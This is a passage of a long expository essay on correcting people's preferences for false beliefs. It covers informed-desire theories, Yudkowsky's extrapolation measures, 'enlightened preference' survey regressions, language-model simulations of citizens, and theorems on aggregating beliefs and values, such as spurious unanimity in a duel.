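Sobel replies that a person need not feel alienated from something just because she doesn't want it yet. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Travellers who ask local people which restaurants are good don't worry that the answer will give them alien desires. The reply works well for food because the advisor and the person advised have similar tastes, but the tactless woman and her advisor differ in what they are able to care about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative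 authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivation. This answer helps only if the woman wishes she were kinder, because the advisor is then helping her live up to her own ideal.

Under Railton's formula, the advisor has to consider the woman's situation, which should rule out some useless advice. Shemmer argues that the formula also prevents the advisor from wanting her to want anything it would be irrational for her to want. The advisor also has to consider how she could rationally come to want something, which depends on what information the advisor could reliably convey to her. Galaxy Joe may therefore be unable to want Carlsmith to want the mirror machines, since he can't explain them. Shemmer presents this as a difficulty for Railton, but it gives a planner a reason to prefer corrections that the person could understand.

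### Why correct desires at all

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, and Sobel responds to it in his 2009 paper. People charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time and they want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to charge it. Subjectivists hold that desires make things good, so Enoch sees no reason for them to improve the desires first. If they do so because informed desires give more plausible answers, they seem to be adjusting their theory to fit a standard that comes from elsewhere. Unlike the worries about first kisses and strangers, this objection applies to minimal correction too, because the man with the petrol really does want what is in the bottle.

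Sobel compares informing a desire to running a careful taste test. The testers have people clean their palates between flavours, and they vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste affects the first taste. They don't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win, because they are trying to make clear what each flavour is like, not which is best. In the same way, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it, and Sobel says this is not really a desire for the marriage as it would be.

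This is convincing in the petrol example, where the man's desire rests on a false description. It is less convincing in another of Sobel's examples, a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Here the information gives the person a new desire rather than revealing an existing one. Sobel also accepts that his argument loses its force if no one can give the person an accurate forecast of the options, so his own example of the first kisses limits the argument's scope. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being.

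Donald Hubin avoids hypothetical desires by counting only what people already want for its own sake. The man already wants a pleasant drink, and he learns from the facts only how to get one. The planner does something close to this when he corrects Nora's probabilities and keeps her values. Enoch replies that Hubin still has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't. Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealization can play. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. If he is right, subjectivists don't need a special justification for idealizing, but they may still have none for requiring full information. Enoch later answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

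Carlsmith has no quarrel with correcting mistakes about means. One of his characters wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. The trouble starts when the procedure also has to settle conflicts between a person's desires, because something has to determine which procedure is right. Carlsmith considers three possibilities:

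- The facts could determine it. But they don't show how to weigh one desire against another, so even a perfectly informed person would still have to decide.
- The person's present attitudes could determine it. But she may be torn about the procedure too, and if her present view always wins, she can never be wrong about it.
- Her idealized attitudes could determine it. But she needs a procedure to find out what they are, and her later approval proves little, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

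Carlsmith allows that different procedures might give much the same answer, at least on easy questions such as whether to devote his life to eating bricks, which hardly any version of him would do. But he concludes that informed selves are only advisors, and the actual person has to choose which of them to follow. When a friend was upset that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend can reject that self. This is good advice for someone deciding how to live, but less useful to a planner who has to act before the person has chosen.

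### Spread, muddle and distance

A planner who can't be sure that an informed self speaks for the actual person can at least ask how far apart they are. Yudkowsky proposed three measures for this, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the informed preference is. There might be a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. Fred might not want the banana if he gets it, but complain if he doesn't.
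- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the preference to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

Elena and Martin are two further examples besides Fred, though Yudkowsky discusses neither. Elena has been a dentist for twenty years. She gave up music at school because a test seemed to show she had no ear for it, but the school had mixed up her results with another pupil's. Martin joined a small religious community at twenty because he believed its founder had foretold a war and a flood, and he has lived there ever since. The founder's letters show that he wrote the prophecies after both events. The ratings below are rough judgements.

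| Case | Spread | Muddle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred and the diamond | Almost none | None, unless he refuses to consider that he is wrong | Short |
| Elena's career | Moderate: she might stay, retrain or take up music in the evenings | Some: she might regret either staying or leaving | Short for wishing she had known, medium for giving up dentistry |
| Martin's religion | Large: he might leave, reform the community or find another reason to believe | Large: he might resent the community and still be unable to bear leaving it | Medium, perhaps long |

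Elena's case shows that the ratings depend on which question is asked. We can easily predict that she would rather have had the right test result at school. Whether she would now leave her patients and colleagues is much harder to predict, because she has come to value them for their own sake. Martin's false belief can be stated as briefly as hers, but his friendships, daily routine and idea of a good life all formed around it. Correcting it is minimal in the number of facts he has to learn, but it may not be minimal in how much of his life he has to reconsider.

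Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires "may converge to some degree". They might, but each man could keep the parts of his religion that never depended on whether God exists, and those parts may differ between the two men.

The measures also leave out how strongly a person rejects a wish. Martin might understand what a secular version of himself would want and be disgusted by it. Yudkowsky reserves long distance for wishes that the person finds incomprehensible, and says explicitly that outrageous ones don't qualify. So a wish that horrifies Martin may be at medium distance, while galaxy Joe's harmless mirrors are at long distance.

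Yudkowsky thinks that distance and spread should weaken a reason to do something much faster than a reason to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. By the same reasoning, a guess about what Elena would want gives a planner little reason to close her practice, but more reason to keep a music school open in case she wants to go. This does not settle whether the planner may ever act against her protest.

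### Growing out of one's own mistakes

Goertzel's point that Fred should discover his own mistakes would apply even if a planner could predict the informed self perfectly. He writes that CEV "wants to bypass the process of individual and collective human mental growth" and give people a world based on where that growth would have led. He suspects that a mind which had resolved all its irrationalities and inconsistencies might no longer feel human. CAV would instead change as people change, although he admits it would probably keep more of their bad sides as a result.

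The objection is weak against correcting simple mistakes, since drinking petrol by mistake doesn't help anyone grow as a person. It is stronger in Elena's case. If someone tells her about the mixed-up results, she still has to work out what they mean for her, and she may learn a good deal about herself by doing so. She loses that chance if a planner works it out for her and rearranges her life to match.

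Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He lists self-reliance among the things people value and CEV should therefore take into account, and he suggests that CEV set a few background rules rather than manage the details of individual lives. If people want to outgrow their mistakes on their own, the extrapolation should reflect that. But it is based on versions of them who have already outgrown those mistakes, and who may no longer care about having done it themselves.

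Railton's version of the informed self, who advises the actual person, deals with this better than one based only on what the informed person would want in her own position. A reader halfway through a detective novel has false beliefs about who the murderer is, and doesn't want anyone to correct them. If she knew the ending, she could no longer want to discover it. But an advisor who knew the ending could still want her to read on without knowing it.

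## Estimating what people would prefer if informed

A planner who can't consult an informed version of each person can look at similar people who already know the facts. If most patients who resemble Nora and know the true risk accept the treatment, the planner infers that she would accept it too if she knew the risk. Political scientists use this method with voters, and economists use it with shoppers. It corrects beliefs only in a model, since nobody in the population learns anything. The planner also doesn't have to separate each person's beliefs from her desires.

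### From a survey to an informed majority

With voters, the usual method starts from a survey and has five steps:

1. Test what each person knows about politics, usually with a short quiz on matters such as who holds which office and what the parties stand for.
2. Ask for their opinion on a policy, and record traits such as income, age, education and party.
3. Fit a formula that predicts opinion from knowledge, traits and the *interactions* between them, which let knowledge affect different groups differently.
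4. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their traits as they are, and predict each person's opinion again.
5. Average the predictions.

*Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, calls this the "enlightened preference" method. With a single trait, the formula in the third step is:

log-odds of support = a + b × knowledge + c × trait + d × knowledge × trait

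Knowledge runs from 0 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of support divided by the chance of opposition, a scale that keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the survey answers. Then:

informed support = average, over everyone surveyed, of the predicted chance of support when knowledge = 1

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is deciding whether to build flats on a disused car park. Every resident takes a quiz on town affairs and either passes or fails.

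| Group | People | Support for the flats |
|---|---|---|
| Renters who pass | 150 | 80 per cent |
| Renters who fail | 450 | 50 per cent |
| Owners who pass | 300 | 20 per cent |
| Owners who fail | 100 | 30 per cent |

At present 435 of the 1,000 people support the flats, or 43.5 per cent. Counting only the people who pass the quiz would lower the figure to 40 per cent, because most of them own their homes. The regression method keeps all 600 renters and 400 owners and estimates what they would support if they were all informed. With so few groups, the formula reproduces the percentages in the table, so it predicts 80 per cent support among renters and 20 per cent among owners. Informed support would therefore be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 per cent, a majority.

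The interaction matters here because informed renters are more likely to want the flats than other renters, while informed owners are less likely to want them than other owners. A formula without the last term has to shift support in both groups in the same direction. It would put informed support at about 52 per cent and predict that 25 per cent of informed owners want the flats, when only 20 per cent do.

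### What the method finds about voters

*Uninformed Votes* (Bartels 1996) applies the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. It tests two reasons why ignorance might do little harm. Voters may use shortcuts that lead them to the choice they would have made if informed, or their mistakes may cancel out across the electorate.

Gerald Ford once tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that familiarity with a group's food was an easy shortcut for judging whether a candidate understood the group's problems. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, asks whether it was also reliable. Ford's mistake did not show that Ronald Reagan, his primary opponent, would have been more sensitive to Mexican American voters.

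Bartels rejected both reasons. He estimated that incumbents did almost five percentage points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have if every voter had been fully informed. But full information would not have changed the winner of any of the six elections. Knowledge may matter more where there are more parties to choose from. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports simulations of six Canadian and six Swedish elections, in which informed voters would probably have changed one Canadian outcome and two Swedish ones.

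Scott Althaus, another political scientist, studied opinions on policy rather than votes. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) uses questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys. He found that surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society because people know little about politics on average and some groups know much less than others. His 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, extends the analysis and holds constant more than a dozen traits, including income, race, religion and party. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that setting knowledge to the maximum moved the average individual's predicted opinion by 12.8 points but the public's overall opinion by only 6.5, since roughly half of the individual movement cancelled out. The simulated public was more conservative than the real one on moral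 questions and the limits of government, but less conservative on the environment and equal rights.

These studies measure general political knowledge, not knowledge of the facts that bear on a particular policy. Someone can name the Speaker of the House and still believe that crime is rising when it is falling. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) examines policy-specific facts, such as the direction of the crime rate and the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. Using surveys and randomized experiments, he found that ignorance of these facts leads many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise hold, and that measures of general knowledge don't adequately capture this effect.

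This makes it unclear what a "fully informed" public is in these studies. The quiz doesn't approach full information in the philosophers' sense, and it may not cover the one false belief that minimal correction would replace. Ahlstrom-Vij defends the quizzes by arguing that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so a few questions can indicate how much someone knows overall. That is a good reason to use a quiz to rank people by knowledge, but a weaker reason to think that the top scorers have no false beliefs about crime or foreign aid.

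### When informed people disagree

The interaction terms settled a dispute over President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut. In a 2005 article, Bartels reported that two-thirds of survey respondents with an opinion approved of the cut, but that better-informed people were much more likely to criticize it. He concluded that the public's support was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, reanalysed the same survey. Bartels's formula gave knowledge the same effect on everyone, so they fitted separate formulas for liberals and conservatives and for Democrats and Republicans. About half of liberals and Democrats with average knowledge or less supported the tax cut, compared with just over a third of the best informed. Among Republicans, support rose with knowledge from 89 to 96 per cent, although knowledge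 had no significant effect for people on the right in the regressions. A planner who used the original formula would have predicted that conservatives would turn against the tax cut if they knew more, even though the best-informed conservatives overwhelmingly favoured it.

Lupia and colleagues take this as evidence that reasonable people can disagree, but the informed Republicans may simply have known better what their party wanted them to think. Ahlstrom-Vij considers a similar objection, based on the political scientist John Zaller's finding that well-informed people are the best at accepting messages from their own side and rejecting the rest. He replies that well-informed people are relying on specialists who share their values, which is a sensible division of labour. But this works only if the specialists have their facts right. If a party's leaders spread a falsehood, its most attentive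 supporters may be the first to believe it, and the formula will count the falsehood as part of what informed people think.

### Pharmacists and headache pills

Economists have a simpler version of the method. Matthew Gentzkow and his colleagues looked at whether people who know about medicines still pay extra for a brand. He calls this "probably the simplest idea you've ever heard of" in WFDD's radio transcript *Why Doesn't Everybody Buy Cheap Generic Headache Medicine?*. A store's own version of a product can cost a third as much as the branded one, according to *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

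Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that pharmacists chose the more expensive national brands of headache remedy 9 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the average consumer. According to Pink Sheet (2013), a drug-industry trade publication, they predicted in an earlier draft that if every household's main shopper had a pharmacist's or doctor's knowledge, national brands would lose 55 per cent of their share of the headache-remedy market, and people would spend 15 per cent less on these remedies overall.

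To infer from pharmacists' choices what other shoppers would choose if informed, one has to assume that a pharmacist and another shopper with the same income want the same things from a headache pill and differ only in knowledge. This is plausible when the branded and cheap pills are physically alike, because there is little for tastes to differ over. It could still be false, because some shoppers may feel better when they take a brand they trust. The choices of a pharmacist who doesn't share that comfort can't show whether it is worth the money to them.

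The researchers also found that chefs bought national brands of staples such as salt and sugar less often than similar people who were not chefs, with a brand share 12 percentage points lower. Chefs probably have different tastes in food, but one would expect them to be fussier than other people, so their preference for cheap salt is stronger evidence that some other shoppers choose the brand by mistake. Across 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that mistakes explain a sizable share of the extra that people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink. A planner who treated every branded purchase as an error would therefore often be wrong.

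### Letting the estimate decide

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using estimates of this kind to decide elections. In his *modelled democracy*, every adult could still take part, but a long interview would replace the ballot. Interviewers would ask people about their political preferences and test their knowledge, and the winner would be the option estimated to have the most support if everyone were informed.

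He argues that a person's informed preference is what she really prefers. Someone who chooses a policy because it cuts immigration, falsely believing that this will help the economy, would later deny that it was what she wanted. He also thinks she would regret her choice in a way that she would not regret a stranger's vote for the same policy, because she had acted against her own preference.

He illustrates the proposal with Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using 1,467 people from the 2017 British Election Study. In this sample, 49.4 per cent of those who voted had chosen Remain. Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum raised the figure to 54.5 per cent. When he added the option of not voting, the figure was 55 per cent.

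The result depends on which traits the formula holds constant. If it held nothing constant, it would describe what an average informed person wants and say little about any particular voter. If it held all her attitudes constant, knowledge could not change her opinion at all. Ahlstrom-Vij tried two alternatives to his main model:

| Traits held constant | Informed support for Remain | Change |
|---|---|---|
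| Demographic traits only | 55.7 per cent | 6.3 points |
| The same, plus party and union membership | 54.5 per cent | 5.1 points |
| The same, plus a scale of authoritarian attitudes | 51.9 per cent | 2.5 points |

All three models give Remain a majority, and he suggests averaging over several reasonable models. But adding one more trait halved the estimated change, and nobody knows how much adding another would alter it. He has a reason to prefer the models without the authoritarianism scale, because knowledge may affect whether a person develops authoritarian leanings. Holding those leanings constant would then hide part of the effect he wants to measure.

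Using the estimate to decide elections would also change how people behave. As Ahlstrom-Vij points out, parties would court the modelled voters instead of the actual ones. They would also have good reason to coach their supporters in the quiz answers, since each coached supporter would count as evidence of what informed people like her want. Using the models only to advise voters avoids this problem. *How to vote well*, a Cardiff University blog post by Ahlstrom-Vij, recommends them as an easy way for a voter to learn how she would probably vote if she were informed. She can weigh the answer and then vote as she likes.

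### Language models as stand-ins

Some researchers now use language models to simulate members of the public. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes models that answer surveys in the role of people with a given background, and "proxy citizens" that stand in for individuals or groups in civic decisions. A planner could question such a model, give it the facts, and ask it again, without having to find people who already know those facts.

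Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how well this works. They first gave six recent language models descriptions of 640 invented Koreans and had them answer eight policy questions from national surveys as those people. Within demographic groups, the main model's simulated opinion differed from real opinion by an average of 29 percentage points. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with the rest tied. Giving the model a person's sex, age and other basic traits reduced its error, but adding a full life story didn't reduce it further.

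Jang and colleagues then simulated a real *deliberative poll*. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes such polls as a way to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and surveyed the panel before and after its members studied and discussed the question. For each language model, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents. The figures below are the percentages in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

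| Stage | Real panel | Six language models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 29 to 89 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34 to 63 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 31 to 49 |

Information slightly raised support in the real panel but lowered it in five of the six models, in one case by 28 points. All six models ended with a majority against resuming. Assuming that the panel would not change its mind would have produced an error of about two points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the models.

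The simulated discussions looked convincing, with agents answering each other and many changing sides. But the final shares were similar when each agent could see only its own earlier contributions. Much of the change therefore did not depend on hearing from other agents. The test was demanding in some ways, because each simulated citizen had only five traits. The agents also had only short summaries and three rounds of debate, while the real panel had expert presentations and three days of discussion. Jang and colleagues think such simulations may still be useful for finding arguments people should consider, but they could not test this directly.

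### The people who already know

Regression has the advantage of starting from real people, but it compares different people instead of the same person before and after she learns something. In the town with the car park, suppose that renters who plan to stay for years follow local politics and want more flats, while those who will soon move away do neither. Suppose also that learning the facts in the quiz would change nobody's mind. Informed support would then still be 43.5 per cent, and the estimate of 56 would be wrong. The survey results would look the same as if the facts did change people's minds, because the survey didn't ask how long people planned to stay.

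In that case the method estimates short-term renters' informed preferences from the interests of long-term ones. Adding a question about future plans would fix this example, but informed people may differ from others in ways that no survey records, such as how much they trust officials or how secure they feel. The same problem affects one of Ahlstrom-Vij's defences of the quiz, which answers a possible objection that the quiz ignores what people learn from hardship or racism. He argues that holding income and race constant preserves this knowledge, but that works only if poor people who pass the quiz have had much the same experiences as poor people who fail it.

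The philosopher David Estlund raised a general version of this worry about unknown bias in his objection to rule by the educated. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that we should build better models when someone names a missing trait, but that the mere possibility of one isn't enough of an objection, since unknown factors could also distort any election. Although no voting system is certain to be free of bias, officials can recount ballots or investigate a blocked polling station. But rechecking the same survey can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of a trait the survey didn't measure.

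Some outside evidence supports the method. In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) applied both the regression method and a deliberative poll to the same respondents. The two gave broadly similar estimates, with modest changes in overall opinion on most issues and substantial changes on a significant minority. The deliberative poll doesn't share the regression's main weakness, since it informs people instead of comparing them with others. But the issues with large changes are the best test of the method, because where opinion hardly moves, two methods can easily agree and a forecast of no change would do nearly as well. Participants in a deliberative poll also discuss the issues, so even close agreement doesn't show that the facts alone changed their minds.

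To validate an estimate, an experiment would have to do four things:

- Researchers record the predicted change for each group, as well as for the whole population, before anyone receives the facts.
- They choose at random who receives the facts and question everyone else again at the same time, so that they don't mistake the effect of a news story for the effect of information.
- They repeat the quiz to check that people have reached the level of knowledge the estimate assumes.
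- The predictions turn out closer to the results than a forecast of no change.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Althaus argued that being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that people can't acquire in a few days. He may be right, but a defender of the method could then blame any failed prediction on too little teaching. The researchers should therefore agree in advance on how much teaching is enough.

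In the town, they would teach a random half of the residents who failed the quiz. If the estimate is right, support should rise from 50 to about 80 per cent among the renters they teach and fall from 30 to about 20 per cent among the owners they teach. If support changes in neither group, the people who already knew the facts wanted something different for reasons other than knowing them, and the planner has no reason to replace 43.5 per cent with 56.

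## Combining preferences when some rest on false beliefs

Even a planner who knew exactly what each person believes and values would still have to turn many people's preferences into one decision. He could do this in four ways:

- Count the preferences as they stand.
- Average people's beliefs, average their values separately, and choose the option that does best by those averages.
- Replace everyone's beliefs with the best-supported ones and combine only the values.
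- Look for a compromise that stays close to people's views but also fits the evidence.

An ordinary referendum counts people's preferences as they are, even those based on false beliefs. An estimate of an informed majority is an attempt to find what most people would prefer if those beliefs were corrected. The choice between these procedures can change the result even when everyone has the same goal.

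### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen about to fight a duel to the death, though either can still back down. Suppose each man values winning at +10, losing at −20 and not fighting at 0. (The paper uses 1, −5 and 0.) Each is 85 per cent sure he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−20) = 5.5 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting.

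They can't both be right about their chances. If p is the probability that the first man wins, the duel is worth:

to the first man: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

to the second man: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

The two men's expected payoffs from the duel always add up to −10. The first man expects to gain only if p, his probability of winning, is above two-thirds, and the second only if p is below one-third, so no single probability makes the duel worthwhile for both.

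If the planner counts the men's preferences as they stand, he allows the duel, because both men want it. If he averages their beliefs, p is 50 per cent, the duel is worth −5 to each man, and he stops it. If he replaces their beliefs, he also stops it, and he doesn't need to know who is the better shot, because the total is −10 either way. This assumes that both men's values count equally. A planner who gave the first man's values nine times as much weight, and was sure that he would win, would allow the duel.

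The two men's agreement is an example of *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice only because they differ in both their beliefs and their desires. Each man wants to be the survivor and expects to be. If they agreed about who was likely to win, at least one of them would back down. Under the *Pareto principle*, a basic rule of welfare economics, a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, so a planner who follows the principle has to let the men fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel must be prevented.

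### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group considers the country's traditional way of life backward and expects the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to end it. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organization will build the bridge once the people agree, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

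He argues that a planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and has to find them in the views of the people concerned. People's preference for an option is not enough, since they may not have considered all its effects. So the planner has to look at why they prefer it, and here their reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but to approve it, the planner would have to decide which group is right, and would then be relying on that group's reasons instead of on the agreement.

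None of this requires anyone to be irrational, and Mongin assumes everyone can defend their view. He also extends the argument to a case without any uncertainty. Both groups now know that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. The cynics want the old way of life gone and accept that the poor will benefit, though they would prefer otherwise. The sentimentalists want to help the poor and accept the loss of the old way of life. Mongin thinks the planner shouldn't endorse this agreement either. That is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken, both groups will get what they expect, and people with different aims often strike bargains like this.

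In other cases, people could check who is wrong. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a society choosing the rule for a vote on a proposed amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so both camps back a two-thirds rule, expecting to win. An opinion poll would show that at least one camp is wrong.

### Why the group cannot follow every agreement

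The Pareto principle also limits how a group can combine its members' beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that form the group's beliefs only from individual beliefs and its values only from individual values. They required the procedure to respect unanimous beliefs and never to choose an option if everyone would prefer another. They proved that any such procedure must be dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular person.

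Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 about a planner who follows the Pareto principle and whose probabilities and values satisfy the same axioms of rational choice as everyone else's. If people differ in both beliefs and values, the planner has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stronger version of the principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no procedure works.

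Changing the stakes of the duel shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the first man gains 1 if he wins and loses 4 if he doesn't, while the second man gains 0.01 either way. The first man puts his chances at 85 per cent, so he expects to gain 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. Both men therefore want the contest, and the Pareto principle requires the group to want it too. But if the group puts the first man's chances at 50 per cent, it expects him to lose 1.5 on average, far more than the second man gains.

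Varying the stakes shows that the group has to put the first man's chances at exactly 85 per cent if his values count at all. Similarly, a contest in which almost everything is at stake for the second man requires the group to put the first man's chances at 15 per cent if the second man's values count. The group can't do both, so it has to ignore one man's values entirely. The argument fails if the Pareto principle applies only where people agree about the probabilities.

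### Keeping the principle where people agree on the odds

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the principle to options for which everyone assigns the same probability to each outcome, such as a bet on a fair coin. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when it combines beliefs and values as follows:

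group's probability of an event = weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1

group's value for an outcome = weighted sum of individuals' values

The proof has four main steps, which the duellists can illustrate:

1. If both men think that an event is 50 per cent likely, they don't care whether they bet on it or against it. The group must not care either, so it also has to put the event at 50 per cent.
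2. Suppose the first man gives events A and B a probability of 85 per cent each and the second man gives them 15 per cent each, but the group thinks A more likely than B. Now toss a fair coin, and consider the event that it lands heads and A happens, or lands tails and B doesn't. Both men put this at 50 per cent, but the group puts it higher, which contradicts the first step. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the two men's probabilities for it.
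3. Similar mixtures of events show that the group's probability has to be a weighted sum.
4. Where everyone agrees on the odds, an earlier theorem by Harsanyi applies, which shows that the group's values are a weighted sum too.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A weight can be zero or negative, and ruling out a dictator requires further conditions. The weights on beliefs need not match those on values. If one member of a group knows the truth, a planner can take the group's beliefs entirely from her while counting everyone's values equally.

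Averaging also causes trouble when new evidence arrives. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) requires the group to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as a rational individual would, so it should make no difference whether the group averages before or after the evidence arrives. Suppose everyone learns that the second duellist has hurt his hand, which multiplies the first man's odds of winning by four. The two men's probabilities that the first man wins rise from 85 and 15 per cent to about 96 and 41 per cent, which average 69 per cent. If the group averages first, its probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

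Dietrich proves that, given minimal respect for unanimity and a continuity condition, a group avoids this inconsistency only if it still adds up values but combines beliefs geometrically. For two people with equal weights, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. The duellists' odds are then 1 to 1 before the news and 4 to 1 after it, whichever step comes first.

### Telling bets from useful agreements

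People can often benefit from an agreement even when they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30 per cent. He offers to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They would both still want the deal if they shared Agnes's belief or Barry's.

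The paper contrasts this with a bet on the price of oil. Two people have a dollar each. One thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is one-third, so each bets their dollar. Each expects to finish with $1.33. But at any single probability, their expected payouts add up to $2, so they can't both expect more than a dollar.

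The *no-betting condition* separates the two cases. Everyone involved must prefer the change, and there must be at least one probability belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared that belief. Nobody has to actually hold it. To apply the test, the planner needs to know people's values and see that they want the change, but he doesn't need to know anything more about their beliefs.

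The paper's first theorem gives another way to test whether such a belief exists. The test is to weight each person's gains and losses and add them up in each possible situation. A suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every choice of weights, the total is positive in at least one situation. The duel fails this test because, with equal weights, the total is negative whoever wins.

One half of the proof is simple. If a shared belief makes everyone expect a gain, the weighted total of their expected gains is positive, so the weighted total of their gains must be positive in at least one situation. The other half uses a plot of the first duellist's expected gain against the second's for every value of p. The plot is a straight line that never enters the region where both gains are positive. Whenever the plot stays out of that region, some set of weights makes the total zero or negative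 in every situation. With more people or more situations, the plot has more dimensions, but the same reasoning applies.

The condition assumes that the planner has already separated beliefs from values. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* also describes a swap of fruit between Alice, who likes apples twice as much as bananas, and Bob, who likes bananas twice as much as apples. The arithmetic is the same as in the oil bet. The swap is good because tastes can't be wrong, whereas at least one of the people betting on oil has the probability wrong. A planner who knows only what people choose can't tell the two cases apart.

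The condition also applies to single proposals and does not rank every option. Using it to rank every option would not be safe, because both lopsided contests pass it. Both men would want the first contest if they shared the first man's belief, and its mirror image if they shared the second man's. A group that had to follow both agreements would again have to ignore one man's values.

In all these results, each person has one exact probability in mind. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and prefer an option only if it does at least as well across the whole range. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one situation, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both think the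 probability of the situation that favours Ann could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

Neither Ann nor Bob can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. If the probability is 80 per cent, the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and if it is 20 per cent, the reform is worth 10 to Bob. A rule that respects their shared doubt would stop the group from ranking the status quo at least as high as the reform, even though the reform leaves them worse off by 40 in total in either situation. Their unanimity is spurious even though they hold the same range of beliefs, because each relies on a different part of that range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under such a rule the group's preferences generally depend on one person's values alone, unless the people whose values count share a single exact probability. They avoid this by applying the rule only when people have the same tastes about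 the outcomes.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Averaging people's beliefs can settle a disagreement without removing an error they all share. Suppose the two people who ask for orange juice, not knowing it is poisonous, each value the drink at 1 and being poisoned at −100, and put the chance of poison at 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. The average is 0.2 per cent, which makes the juice worth 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−100) = 0.798, so the planner pours it. Changing the weights doesn't help unless some are negative, because every other average lies between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and the juice is worth refusing only above about 1 per cent. Averaging also can't correct a false fear shared by all the residents of a town.

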